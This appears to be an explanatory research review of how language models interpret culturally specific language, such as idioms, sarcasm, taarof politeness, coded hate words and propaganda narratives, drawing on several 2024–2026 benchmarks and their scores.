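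When the models were given an explanation of each idiom instead of the idiom, their average rose from 50% to 72%. Much of their difficulty with connotation therefore comes from failing to recognise what the idiom means. But they still got more than a quarter of the labels wrong when given the meaning. Some of those errors may have arisen because native speakers had labelled the idioms rather than the dictionary-style explanations, which can be more neutral.

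### How a Vietnamese taunt becomes advice

The Vietnamese saying *Tốt mẽ khoe màu* mocks people who are all show, but models often interpret it as advice to be humble, according to *VIVID* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Both readings are critical of showing off, but only the mockery has a target. If someone posted the saying under a photo of a politician's new car, a Vietnamese reader would recognize an insult, while a model that had learned the humble reading would interpret it as a harmless remark about modesty.

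VIVID, published in August 2026, contains 1,636 idioms and proverbs from two standard dictionaries. Do and colleagues sorted them by five sources of difficulty, which they chose partly by looking at models' mistakes. GPT-4.1 proposed the labels, and two native speakers kept only the items they agreed on. A saying can have several labels.

Each model explained the sayings in its own words. GPT-4.1 then graded the explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and fit with what native speakers understand. Its grades agreed well with those of two native speakers (kappa 0.792). These are the average grades when the prompt contained no solved examples.

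| Source of difficulty | Share of sayings | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, irony or implied judgement | 46.9% | 2.44 | 2.19 |
| Rare or archaic words | 46.1% | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| Literary words of Chinese origin | 40.2% | 2.86 | 3.04 |
| Farming lore and customs | 18.9% | 2.39 | 2.15 |
| No figurative meaning at all | 16.5% | 2.43 | 1.70 |
| All sayings | | 2.46 | 2.29 |

The last difficulty, which MIDI also found, is that models read too much into some sayings. They interpret one that only describes a buffalo's hide as a metaphor for someone's character.

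On VIVID, models scored about the same on sayings that carry sarcasm or judgement as on the rest, so the benchmark does not show that tone is harder for them than vocabulary or folk knowledge. On *CFMS* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, most models identified sarcasm better than metaphor. VIVID's scoring could miss a difference, however, because each grade covers the whole explanation, and an answer that gets the subject right but misses the taunt can still earn points.

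The scores by theme fit the idea that models miss criticism more easily than praise. GPT-4o averaged 2.32 on sayings that criticise and 3.08 on sayings about virtue, and Gemini had a similar gap, but only about 50 of the sayings are about virtue. Do and colleagues also read the answers and describe what they call pragmatic flattening, where a model replaces sarcasm or irony with a neutral tone, but they don't count how often it happened.

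Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's average score from 2.46 to 2.04. Do and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the examples' moralising style. Without the examples, GPT-4o correctly explained one phrase as being about recovery from an illness, but with them it read the phrase as a metaphor for immaturity. Reading *Tốt mẽ khoe màu* as a lesson makes the same mistake of treating description or mockery as moral instruction. Gemini's average rose with examples from 2.29 to 2.60, the best result of the eight models and just over half the available points.

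Models can also label a saying as criticism when it isn't. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini sort the sayings into seven themes, and both put a phrase that literally describes repetitive eating under criticism. GPT-4o chose the right theme for 52% of the sayings and Gemini for 54%, compared with the 29% they would have scored by answering "criticism" every time.

### What the Nigerian study tested

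Nigerians switch between Standard English, Nigerian English, Pidgin and mixtures of these, and Achi argues that switching can itself convey tone. Someone who switches from Standard English to Pidgin mid-sentence may be signalling sarcasm, rising anger or solidarity. If so, a model that treats all Nigerian text as one kind of English cannot detect the signal, even when it understands every word.

The June 2026 study did not test this claim about register, though it is plausible. Achi, whose company works in media monitoring, wrote 30 short utterances, described the situation for each, and was the only person to label them. Three models then had to identify, among other things, each utterance's register and whether it was ironic. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the register right for only 10 of the 30 utterances, but it got irony right for 28 of the 29 that had an irony label.

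Achi writes that mistakes about register carry over into a model's other judgements. Gemini's irony score doesn't show this. It is more likely that the descriptions revealed the irony, because a model can infer it from reading about a mechanic and a third failed repair, without recognising the Pidgin. To test Achi's claim, a researcher would have to present the same remark in the same situation with and without the switch into Pidgin, and check whether the model's interpretation changed.

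The lack of definitions may also partly explain the low register score. In the first run, Gemini saw only the names of the four registers. When the prompt explained them and added advice on reading intent, Gemini got 22 right, though its irony score fell by one item. It also did well on the ten utterances whose words and intent conflict, getting eight right in the first run and nine with the expanded prompt.

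GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the extra advice did not help them. Achi concludes that general ability and cultural competence are separate. The ranking could easily change, because the study used only 30 invented items, one run per prompt and one person's labels.

Larger tests should copy one item in the set, "Dem don start again" (roughly "They've started again"). The item gives no context, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell what the speaker means. Social media posts often reach moderators without context too. Most tests of tone don't offer "can't tell" as an answer, so they reward models for guessing.

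### Sarcasm in real posts

Models look less capable when tested on posts written by real people. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Reddit comments from Australian, British and Indian forums and had a native speaker of each variety of English label the sarcasm. They then trained nine models further on the labelled comments and tested them on new ones. Six of the nine were older models that classify text but do not write it, such as BERT, so the scores are a poor guide to the chatbots of 2026 and the comparison between varieties is more useful.

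| | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average macro-F1 of nine models | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Macro-F1 from never answering "sarcastic" | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Share of comments labelled sarcastic | 42% | 22% | 13% |
| Sarcastic comments to learn from (approx.) | 740 | 220 | 220 |
| Kappa between two native speakers | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The second and fourth rows are calculated from each set's published size and share of sarcasm. In Indian English, the models scored only 0.09 higher than a model that never detects sarcasm. Srirag and colleagues stress that models do worst on Indian English, which most of its speakers use alongside another language. The amount of training data could explain much of the ranking. The Indian and British sets had about the same number of sarcastic comments for training, and the models scored almost the same on both. The Australian set had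 more than three times as many.

BESSTIE has no human accuracy score to compare with the models' results. The closest measure is the kappa, for which a second native speaker relabelled 50 texts in each variety of English. A kappa of around 0.5 means that speakers of the same variety often disagree about whether a stranger is being sarcastic, so no model could match the labels perfectly.

In a further experiment, training Mistral Small, one of the two best models, on one variety of English improved its sarcasm scores on that variety and lowered them on the others. Its scores for plain positive or negative sentiment held up much better across varieties. Srirag and colleagues take this as a sign that sarcasm relies on local knowledge. The different rates of sarcasm probably contributed too. Sarcasm is about three times as common in the Australian comments as in the Indian ones, so a model trained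 on the Australian comments will predict it too often in the Indian ones.

The problem is harder for moderators when mock praise carries hatred. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) collects 479 entries about Greeks, Jews and refugees from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish discussion site. In one, under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach in Istanbul, the writer calls them "our brothers" and asks whether they shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. The annotators labelled it as hate speech. Under another title, about whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world, someone answers that minibus and taxi drivers do. That answer is also sarcastic, but it mocks the question and attacks nobody.

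Classifiers trained on ordinary Turkish hate speech missed more of the hate when it was sarcastic. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which were given only an instruction, kept their recall higher but lost a lot of precision, so they flagged more harmless jokes like the one about taxi drivers. A little of that loss would happen anyway, because 47% of the sarcastic entries are hateful, compared with 55% of the plain ones, and precision falls when hateful entries are rarer. But Metin and Keküllüoğlu call the drop substantial, and it suggests that the models react to a hostile topic combined with a mocking tone without identifying whom the mockery is aimed at.

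As instructed, the annotators first worked out what the writer of a sarcastic entry really meant and only then decided whether the entry was hateful. Before they discussed their disagreements, the three agreed more about hate (0.755 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa) than about sarcasm (0.659).

Giving models audio of the speaker's voice has so far made them worse at detecting sarcasm. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, gave two of Alibaba's Qwen models sarcastic and sincere speech in Mandarin and English. Adding the audio produced more false alarms, in which sincere speech was labelled sarcastic, without catching more sarcasm. The models seemed to rely on raised pitch and irregular pauses, a stereotype of expressive speech that does not match how speakers of either language mark sarcasm. Altering only the pitch and pauses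 of recordings produced false alarms up to 60% of the time.

### When an Iranian offer is not an offer

At the end of a ride in Iran, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time." This is an example of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to decline. An Iranian passenger would recognise this and insist on paying, but a visitor might mistake the offer for a literal one, thank the driver and get out.

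Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues wrote 450 role-play scenarios of this kind for *We Politely Insist* (2025), drawing on academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed them. Custom calls for taarof in 70% of the scenarios, and it would be out of place in the rest. Whether it is appropriate often depends on status. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone should accept, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

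The model played one of the two people and replied freely. GPT-4 then judged whether the reply met the expectation. Its judgements agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 from each of three groups.

| Accuracy (%), scenarios in English | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
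| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models (range) | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama trained further on Persian text. A model that always takes an offer at face value will be right whenever taarof is out of place, so the high scores in the right-hand column do not show that these models can identify when to drop the ritual.

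An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations where taarof was due. Typical failures were accepting an offer straight away, answering a compliment with plain thanks and making a request directly, all of which are good manners in much of the English-speaking world.

The models had learned more about taarof than these scores suggest. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek rose from 36.6% to 68.6% where taarof was expected, which put it above the heritage speakers, who had answered in English. GPT-4o gained 33 points and Claude 25, while Llama and Dorna gained 11 to 13. The larger models had evidently learned the custom but failed to apply it in English, even though every scenario stated that it took place in Iran. Removing the country's name had almost no effect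 on their scores. The people most likely to need help, such as visitors who ask in English how to answer an Iranian host, are therefore likely to get worse answers.

The benchmark treats one response as correct in each scenario, but native speakers departed from it nearly a fifth of the time, so a perfect score would not show complete command of the etiquette. Some replies also matched the expected response for the wrong reason. In one scenario, a woman offers to pay for dinner with a friend, and custom requires the friend to insist on paying. GPT-4o did insist, but explained that in "our culture" the man covers the meal. Nothing in the scenario indicated that the friend was a man, and the custom applies regardless of sex. Several non-Iranian participants gave the same explanation.

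## Do models recognise coded words and historical tropes?

Models often decode a disguised word when its spelling or sound resembles the original. They seem to do worse when the code is an ordinary word spelled normally, because nothing in the text signals a second meaning.

A coded word works because outsiders see an ordinary term while insiders see the person or group it stands for. Writers often use codes to get past moderators and automatic filters. Unlike idioms, which can keep their meaning for centuries, codes no longer hide anything once everyone knows them, so people keep inventing new ones.

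### When "Swedes" are not Swedish

On parts of the French internet, "Suédois" (Swedes) is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. In *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to explain a forum comment which said that something was "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes". The model explained it as a price comparison and suggested that "Swedes" might refer to the cost of living in Sweden. A reader who knew the code would probably see a complaint about what immigrants cost the public.

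Delaval and colleagues point out that a person who didn't know the code would probably make the same mistake. To judge such a comment, even a native speaker has to know the slang used in that online community at the time.

GPT-4o mini did recognise the pun in another comment, where the writer had misspelt Adolf Hitler's name so that it still sounded right when read aloud. The odd spelling was a clue because no such name exists, whereas "Suédois" is a normal word.

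Because slang dates quickly, Delaval and colleagues prefer a model that reasons from context to one that memorises names and codes. Reasoning from context suits the misspelt name but is of little use for a nine-word comment about prices and teachers. The rest of the forum thread might have helped.

Coded words can also go undetected in the data researchers use to train and test models. GPT-4o mini gave the first labels to the 53,622 comments in the French dataset, and people checked only the roughly 10% that it had not confidently labelled harmless. In a trial on 500 comments, human annotators agreed with virtually all of the automatic "harmless" labels. But if neither the model nor the annotators recognise a code, they will agree that a comment using it is harmless, and a model trained on the data will learn the same mistake.

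### Hidden complaints in Chinese reviews

The most detailed count of how often models notice coded words comes from restaurant and shop reviews, where the stakes are lower. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected 7,744 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews of American businesses, 900 of which contain coded language. "Newspaper eat" is a literal translation of one code. The Chinese for "not tasty" (*bu hao chi*) sounds like "newspaper eat" (*bao chi*) when said quickly, so Chinese readers can recognise the complaint but people relying on a translation see nonsense.

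The researchers sorted the codes into seven classes by how writers make them:

- words that sound like the intended ones and form a real phrase
- words that sound like the intended ones but form nonsense
- letters or phonetic symbols in place of characters
- emoji in place of words
- characters or symbols that look like the intended ones
- sound-alikes that pass through another language
- ciphers, where the whole sentence is unreadable

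"Suédois" doesn't fit any of these classes, because it neither sounds nor looks like the name of the group it refers to. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence on whether models recognise coded words whose sound and spelling give no hint of their meaning. Even within the benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2 was worse at identifying sound-alikes that form a real phrase (F1 of 0.47) than those that form nonsense (0.59).

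Five models also classified each review as containing coded language or not. The prompt included a definition of the term and examples. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Coded reviews found, of 900 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 830 | 410 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 720 | 320 |
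| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 710 | 210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 390 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 610 | 1,140 |

Gemini and DeepSeek have almost the same F1 score, but Gemini found about 120 more coded reviews and raised about 200 more false alarms. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem in practice, because codes are rare. When Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews in full, they found only 19 with coded language (0.35%), compared with 12% in the finished benchmark. At Gemini's error rates, 10,000 ordinary reviews would yield about 32 correct detections and 600 false alarms. The false-alarm estimate may be too high, since the benchmark includes roughly 1,500 harmless reviews that had looked suspicious enough for the researchers to check.

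The recall figures, however, are probably too high for new codes. The researchers found most of the coded reviews by searching for codes already on a list and adding new ones as they went, so they would have missed many that nobody had recorded. Of the 184 distinct codes they found, 111 appear only once. The most common one, which appears 102 times, is a cute way to write a grammatical particle and doesn't hide a complaint.

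A model can also notice a code without understanding it. In another test, models predicted how many stars each reviewer had given. GPT-5 mini's mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual stars, was 0.52 on ordinary reviews and 0.68 on coded ones. It fell to 0.55 when the researchers replaced the codes with their plain meanings, and to 0.65 when they masked them. Since masking the codes didn't increase the error, the model seems to have got nothing useful from them. DeepSeek's error was about the same with the codes (0.80) as with their plain meanings (0.82), so something else made those reviews hard for it.

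### Recognising a trope

The wording of a trope may be clear, but a reader needs to know the history of the accusation to recognise it. Studies of anti-Muslim posts and of reports on antisemitic incidents both found that models recognise some tropes much better than others.

Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse*, collected posts from extremist platforms, mostly the message board 4chan. They asked GPT-4 to score the posts for hatred of Muslims from 0 to 1. Posts containing distorted words for Muslims or Islam averaged 0.88. The average alone doesn't show that GPT-4 understood these words, because the sample had no harmless posts for comparison. However, GPT-4 did identify the words as slurs in its explanations.

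GPT-4 was less reliable with ordinary-looking words. One post used a common Muslim man's name as a generic insult. GPT-4 did not mention this, although it gave the post the maximum score because of an obvious slur elsewhere. It scored a post about "Mohammedan friends" at 0.1, noting that the word was outdated and might offend some people, but a post about "mohammedan wretches" at 0.9. The scores seem to have depended on how hostile the surrounding words were.

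Annotators with knowledge of Islam had sorted the posts into five tropes, and GPT-4 then tried to do the same. It recognised 90% of the posts attacking the Prophet Muhammad and 88% of those attacking Islam as a religion, but only 60% of those with racial stereotypes, 48% of those presenting Muslim immigrants as a threat and 43% of those with stereotypes about oppressed Muslim women. Mustafa and colleagues noticed that the easier categories had recurring telltale words.

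The prompt told GPT-4 that the posts were Islamophobic and asked it only to choose a category, so these figures don't mean that it judged more than half of the posts about Muslim women harmless. It could choose only one category, but a post can easily be both racist and hostile to immigrants. Some of the answers counted as errors therefore name a second trope that the post also contains.

Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on 4,410 short reports of incidents at American universities and colleges. The AMCHA Initiative, a non-profit that fights antisemitism, had written and labelled the reports. Because people disagree about how to define antisemitism, the researchers kept only the categories that count as antisemitic under both of two leading definitions. One of these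 categories is "historical", which covers old tropes such as the myth that Jews secretly control governments and the media.

GPT-4o's F1 on historical tropes rose from 61.8% when the prompt only named the categories to 74.7% when it also defined them. The definition described the conspiracy myth, which may have helped the model apply what it had already learned about the trope. It also explained what "historical" meant, which isn't obvious from the word alone. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

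One report described chalk writing on a campus that read "Ye was Right", a reference to antisemitic remarks by the rapper formerly known as Kanye West. Most of the tested combinations of model and prompt missed the historical tropes. To recognise them, a reader has to remember what Ye said and know where those ideas came from. The models' task was still easier than a moderator's, because the report stated that the remarks were antisemitic, while a moderator looking at a photo of the pavement would have only the three words.

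GPT-4o did much worse on articles from student newspapers. Of 224 articles selected with keywords about Jews, Israel, Palestine and Gaza, experts judged that 19 described an antisemitic incident. With definitions in the prompt, GPT-4o found 10 of the 19 and wrongly flagged another 27 articles, though 19 is too few for a precise estimate. It had flagged none of several thousand invented articles about events such as Passover meals and folk-dance classes, but those were easy to recognise as harmless. Halevy and colleagues suggest using the model as a first filter for human reviewers, but it missed nearly half of the incidents, so reviewers would need another way to find those.

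### Which kinds of hate carry over between languages?

Many languages have little labelled hate speech, so developers want to train a model in one language and use it in another. This seems to work best for open abuse. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on data in each of 14 languages, then tested every copy on all 14.

Models tested in the language they were trained on had macro-F1 scores between 75 and 96. Scores in other languages varied widely. The English-trained model scored 78 on French, and the Indonesian-trained model scored 79 on Persian, one point below the Persian-trained model. But the Bengali-trained model scored 42 on German, and the Chinese-trained model scored 38 on Arabic. Random guessing would score about 50 on those two tests, so these models probably gave the same answer for most posts.

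Transfer tended to be better between similar languages, with a correlation of 0.46. Adding more languages to the training data did not always improve results. A model trained on all 14 languages scored 64 on Persian, while one trained on a group of languages that had transferred well to each other scored 83.

In examples that Bokaei and colleagues read, the Spanish-trained model recognised crude insults against feminists in Chinese but missed a remark that the Yang family had ruined a Tang emperor's reputation. The remark refers to Yang Guifei, the consort whom tradition blames for an eighth-century rebellion, and the writer was using her story against women in general. The Korean-trained model did better on posts of this kind. The Urdu-trained model missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali-trained one caught.

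Shared culture could explain these results, since Korean readers are more likely than Spanish ones to know Chinese history. Bokaei and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because they did not measure culture and the datasets differ in other ways. The Urdu data, for example, contain many explicit slurs, so training on them does little to prepare a model for subtler wording in any language.

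### Abuse left up, legitimate posts taken down

About half the posts in most of these 14 tests were hateful, a far higher share than on a real platform. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy. Given Twitter's volume, that still comes to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day.

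Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter removed fewer than the missing 20%, because some of those were deleted by their writers. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind only 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Hateful tweets disappeared only slightly more often than other tweets, and those calling for violence were no more likely to disappear than the rest.

Leaving the decisions to a model would not have solved the problem. GPT-5.1, given an instruction but no examples, caught most of the hate only by also flagging a great many tweets that were not hateful. The specialised classifiers faced the same trade-off, and performance was particularly poor in non-European languages. Many of the classifiers' false alarms were rude tweets that didn't attack a protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, so automatic removal could silence people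 reporting abuse.

The French benchmark shows the same tendency. GPT-4o caught 99% of the toxic comments but also flagged 30% of the harmless ones. So a model can flag far too many harmless comments and still miss a coded word such as "Suédois".

The classifiers were more useful for deciding which tweets moderators should review first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% that the best classifier for each language scored as most hateful, and roughly one in 22 tweets in that group was hateful. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that with enough moderators working this way, Twitter could have prevented 80% of users' exposure to hate in English for about 1.3% of its annual revenue. With the staff numbers it later reported, it would have prevented about a quarter of exposure on average across six languages, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. They conclude that hate persists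 because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits.

That conclusion is convincing for hate that a classifier can at least rank as suspicious, but less convincing for coded words. A classifier that takes "Suédois" to mean Swedes will give the post a low score, and no moderator will see it. The study may also undercount coded hate. The annotators saw only the text of each tweet and the majority decided the label, so two annotators who didn't know a code could outvote one who did.

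Human moderators often lack the local knowledge too. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua through interviews, focus groups and a survey of 562 frequent social media users. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), which compares all four cases, reports that companies often have moderators from one country review posts from a whole region. A Moroccan moderator may have to judge Tunisian posts, even though some words have different connotations in the two countries. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead gives moderators posts in their native language. Its users were largely satisfied, though it is unclear whether this would work on a much larger platform.

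Users in all four studies complained about hate speech and harassment that platforms had left up. Tamil and Quechua speakers were especially worried about wrongful removals, and were more likely than the others to think that companies wanted to silence them. These are users' experiences and beliefs, so they show that people encounter both harms but not how often.

Each of the four languages also has its own, more detailed report. According to Thakur's summary in *New CDT research report*, *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) found that poor training data for North African dialects make automated moderation less accurate. *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* (Thakur, 2025) notes that many platforms now use language models to support moderation. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting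 harmful content in these languages.

Translating posts into English before checking them causes further errors. Poynter (2025) describes an internal document from Meta, the owner of Facebook, which warned that bad translations could lead the company to remove harmless posts or leave harmful ones up. The whistleblower Frances Haugen made the document public in 2021, so Meta's methods may have changed since. But the risk is easy to see with coded words, because a code based on sound rarely survives translation. A moderator who reads the translation "newspaper eat" can't hear the original words, and their sound was the only clue to what the writer meant.

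People also use coded language to protect themselves from bad moderation. Elswah and colleagues found that users changed letters, added emoji and avoided certain words to stop platforms from removing posts the users considered legitimate. Some people in the Andes posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because nobody seemed to be moderating Quechua. A model that was better at decoding such posts would expose these users along with the people spreading hate, and a platform that wrongly removes their plain posts would then remove the disguised ones too.

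## Can models detect slanted framing and propaganda narratives in regional news?

Models detect propaganda best when a text states it openly. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, they were fairly good at recognising a well-known conspiracy theory in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese headlines about immigration. They were much worse at choosing the right propaganda narratives from a long list, where the best systems had F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.54. Small classifiers trained on labelled examples sometimes did as well as language models hundreds of times their size.

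### One headline, three tasks

A newspaper in an EU country might print the headline "Brussels freezes our grandmothers to punish Moscow" above a story about gas prices. Researchers could ask a model three different questions about it.

Researchers can ask a model to name a text's frame, which is the aspect of the issue that the text emphasizes. An article about sanctions might emphasize their cost to households, while another about the same events might emphasize security or international law. Researchers usually give the model a fixed list of frames. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues, 2026) uses nine, including economy, security, morality and identity.

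Researchers could also ask the model to mark the persuasion technique. The answer is a span of text with one or more labels. For example, "freezes our grandmothers" is both loaded language and an appeal to fear.

Or they could ask it to match the headline to a known narrative, in this case that sanctions hurt the countries that impose them. *PolyNarrative* (2025), a multilingual dataset of news articles, counts both implied and explicit claims as narratives.

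A text can change in one of these respects and stay the same in the others, as two more invented headlines show.

| Headline | Frame | Technique | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels freezes our grandmothers to punish Moscow | Economy | Loaded language, appeal to fear | Sanctions backfire |
| Heating bills up 40% since gas sanctions | Economy | None | Perhaps the same |
| Sanctions starve the Kremlin's war machine | Economy | Loaded language | Sanctions work |

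A model that labels every headline "economy" gets every frame right without detecting that the first and third take opposite sides. Such frames are closer to topics than to implicit framing in the earlier sense. The second headline's narrative is uncertain because the headline could come from either a propaganda outlet or a statistics office.

Narratives are useful for monitoring because they change more slowly than the posts that carry them. Makovska (2026), in *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels*, argues that grouping related claims into narratives lets analysts follow them as people reword them and move them between platforms. Checking each post would take far more work than fact-checkers can do.

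### Frames change with the audience

In *Narratives at Conflict* (2024), an early study of framing across languages, Antonina Sinelnik and Dirk Hovy examined about 8,000 articles in four languages from Russian-backed disinformation campaigns. The campaigns consistently favoured different frames depending on the audience's language. Two prominent automatic frame-detection tools performed poorly on the articles and often disagreed with each other. Both tools are older than the chatbots in later tests, so the study is better evidence of how the campaigns worked than of what models can do now.

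News outlets can also tell incompatible stories without contradicting each other. Mohanty and colleagues collected 246,000 articles about the war in Ukraine from eleven outlets in Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and the United States. In their first analyses, the outlets differed in which topics they covered and whom they blamed, but did not directly refute each other's accounts. A model that reads one article at a time cannot detect what the outlet chose not to cover.

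Mohanty and colleagues translated the Russian and Chinese articles into English before labelling them. Translation makes topics easier to compare across languages, but it can lose differences in connotation. Word choice mattered a lot in this war. Within 48 hours of invading, Russia banned its media from calling the invasion a "war".

### Immigration headlines in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese

*PARTISANLENS* (Maggini, Piot and colleagues, January 2026) presents a dataset of 1,617 headlines about immigration from 329 news outlets. For each language, three native speakers labelled every headline without seeing which outlet it came from. They judged whether the headline was "hyperpartisan" (extremely one-sided), whether it was for, against or neutral towards immigration, and whether it contained the replacement conspiracy theory, which falsely claims that someone is deliberately replacing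 native populations with migrants.

The researchers then tested four models. Three were open language models, which they tested with and without solved examples, and again after training them on the labelled headlines. The fourth, mBERT, is a small classifier from 2018 that has to be trained. These are some of the macro-F1 scores.

| Model | One-sided | Replacement theory | Attitude to immigration |
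|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, trained | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ten examples | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ten examples | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, ten examples | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The replacement theory was the easiest to detect, probably because it has a distinctive vocabulary. A model that never detected it would score about 0.46, so 0.8 is a good result. mBERT scored highest, with about one six-hundredth as many parameters as the large Llama model. But Llama scored almost as high with no training on the headlines, which is a big advantage in a language with no labelled headlines.

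These scores may be too high for subtle versions of the theory. Maggini and colleagues started with about 400,000 headlines, but the theory appeared in fewer than 1% of them, so they used Llama 3.1 8B to find promising ones. The theory appears in 13% of the finished dataset. If Llama missed a headline that only hinted at replacement, it had little chance of getting into the test. Nemo rarely raised false alarms, but it missed the less obvious cases even among the headlines that did get in.

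Attitude to immigration looks harder, with a best score of 0.61, partly because it has three possible labels and one is very rare. Only four of the 525 Spanish headlines favoured immigration, so a few mistakes on those can lower the average a lot.

### How close do models come to human agreement?

Maggini and colleagues also compared each annotator's labels with those of Llama 3.3 70B after training on the dataset, and with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which was given only an instruction. The table gives the average Cohen's kappa.

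| | Spanish | Italian | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-sided:** people with each other | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini with people | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Llama with people | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| **Replacement theory:** people with each other | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 mini with people | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Llama with people | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| **Attitude:** people with each other | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
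| GPT-5 mini with people | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Llama with people | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

GPT-5 mini came close to human agreement only on the attitude of Italian headlines. On one-sided headlines, both models agreed with people least in Portuguese. The Portuguese figures for the replacement theory are unreliable because only nine headlines contained it.

The annotators had more guidance than GPT-5 mini. They practised over several rounds while the researchers refined the guidelines, but the model's prompt defined a one-sided headline in a single sentence, as one with strong ideological bias or emotionally charged language. Some of the gap may therefore come from the models and the annotators using different definitions. That can't explain all of it, since Llama had trained on the annotators' labels and still agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other.

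Some of the mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. *Imigrantes* is Portuguese for "immigrants", but it is also the name of a Brazilian highway, and a model failed to work out from context which was meant. Maggini and colleagues also report that the word for "invading" has different connotations in the three languages and that the model interpreted it too rigidly.

Quotations and irony also led to disagreements between people and models. In one Italian headline, the Five Star Movement, an opposition party, asks whether the minister Francesco Lollobrigida is talking about "ethnic replacement" and calls him ignorant rather than racist. The headline contains the key phrase of the conspiracy theory, but the party is mocking him for using it. Another headline quotes Donald Trump saying that immigration poisons the country's blood. It isn't clear whether such a headline is one-sided or simply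 reports a one-sided remark. Maggini and colleagues list both headlines as examples but do not count how often each type of error occurred.

### Matching an article to a list of narratives

The largest recent test of narrative detection was a public competition, *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025). Competitors received about 2,400 articles on climate change and the war in Ukraine, in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian. They also received a list of eleven broad narratives about the war and ten about climate, each divided into narrower ones. An article could contain several narratives, and a system had to find all of the narrow ones.

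One of the articles complains that the West is cancelling Russian culture. It reports that the Munich Philharmonic cut its ties with the conductor Valery Gergiev and that Carnegie Hall in New York cancelled concerts by the pianist Denis Matsuev. Both events happened, so a fact-checker who verified only those claims would find nothing wrong. But the article doesn't mention that Munich's mayor had asked Gergiev to distance himself from the invasion and that Gergiev had not done so. The annotators labelled the article with the broad narrative "Russia is the victim" and the narrow one "The West is Russophobic".

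The scores below are averages of each article's F1. Human agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

| | Bulgarian | English | Hindi | Portuguese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Random guessing | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
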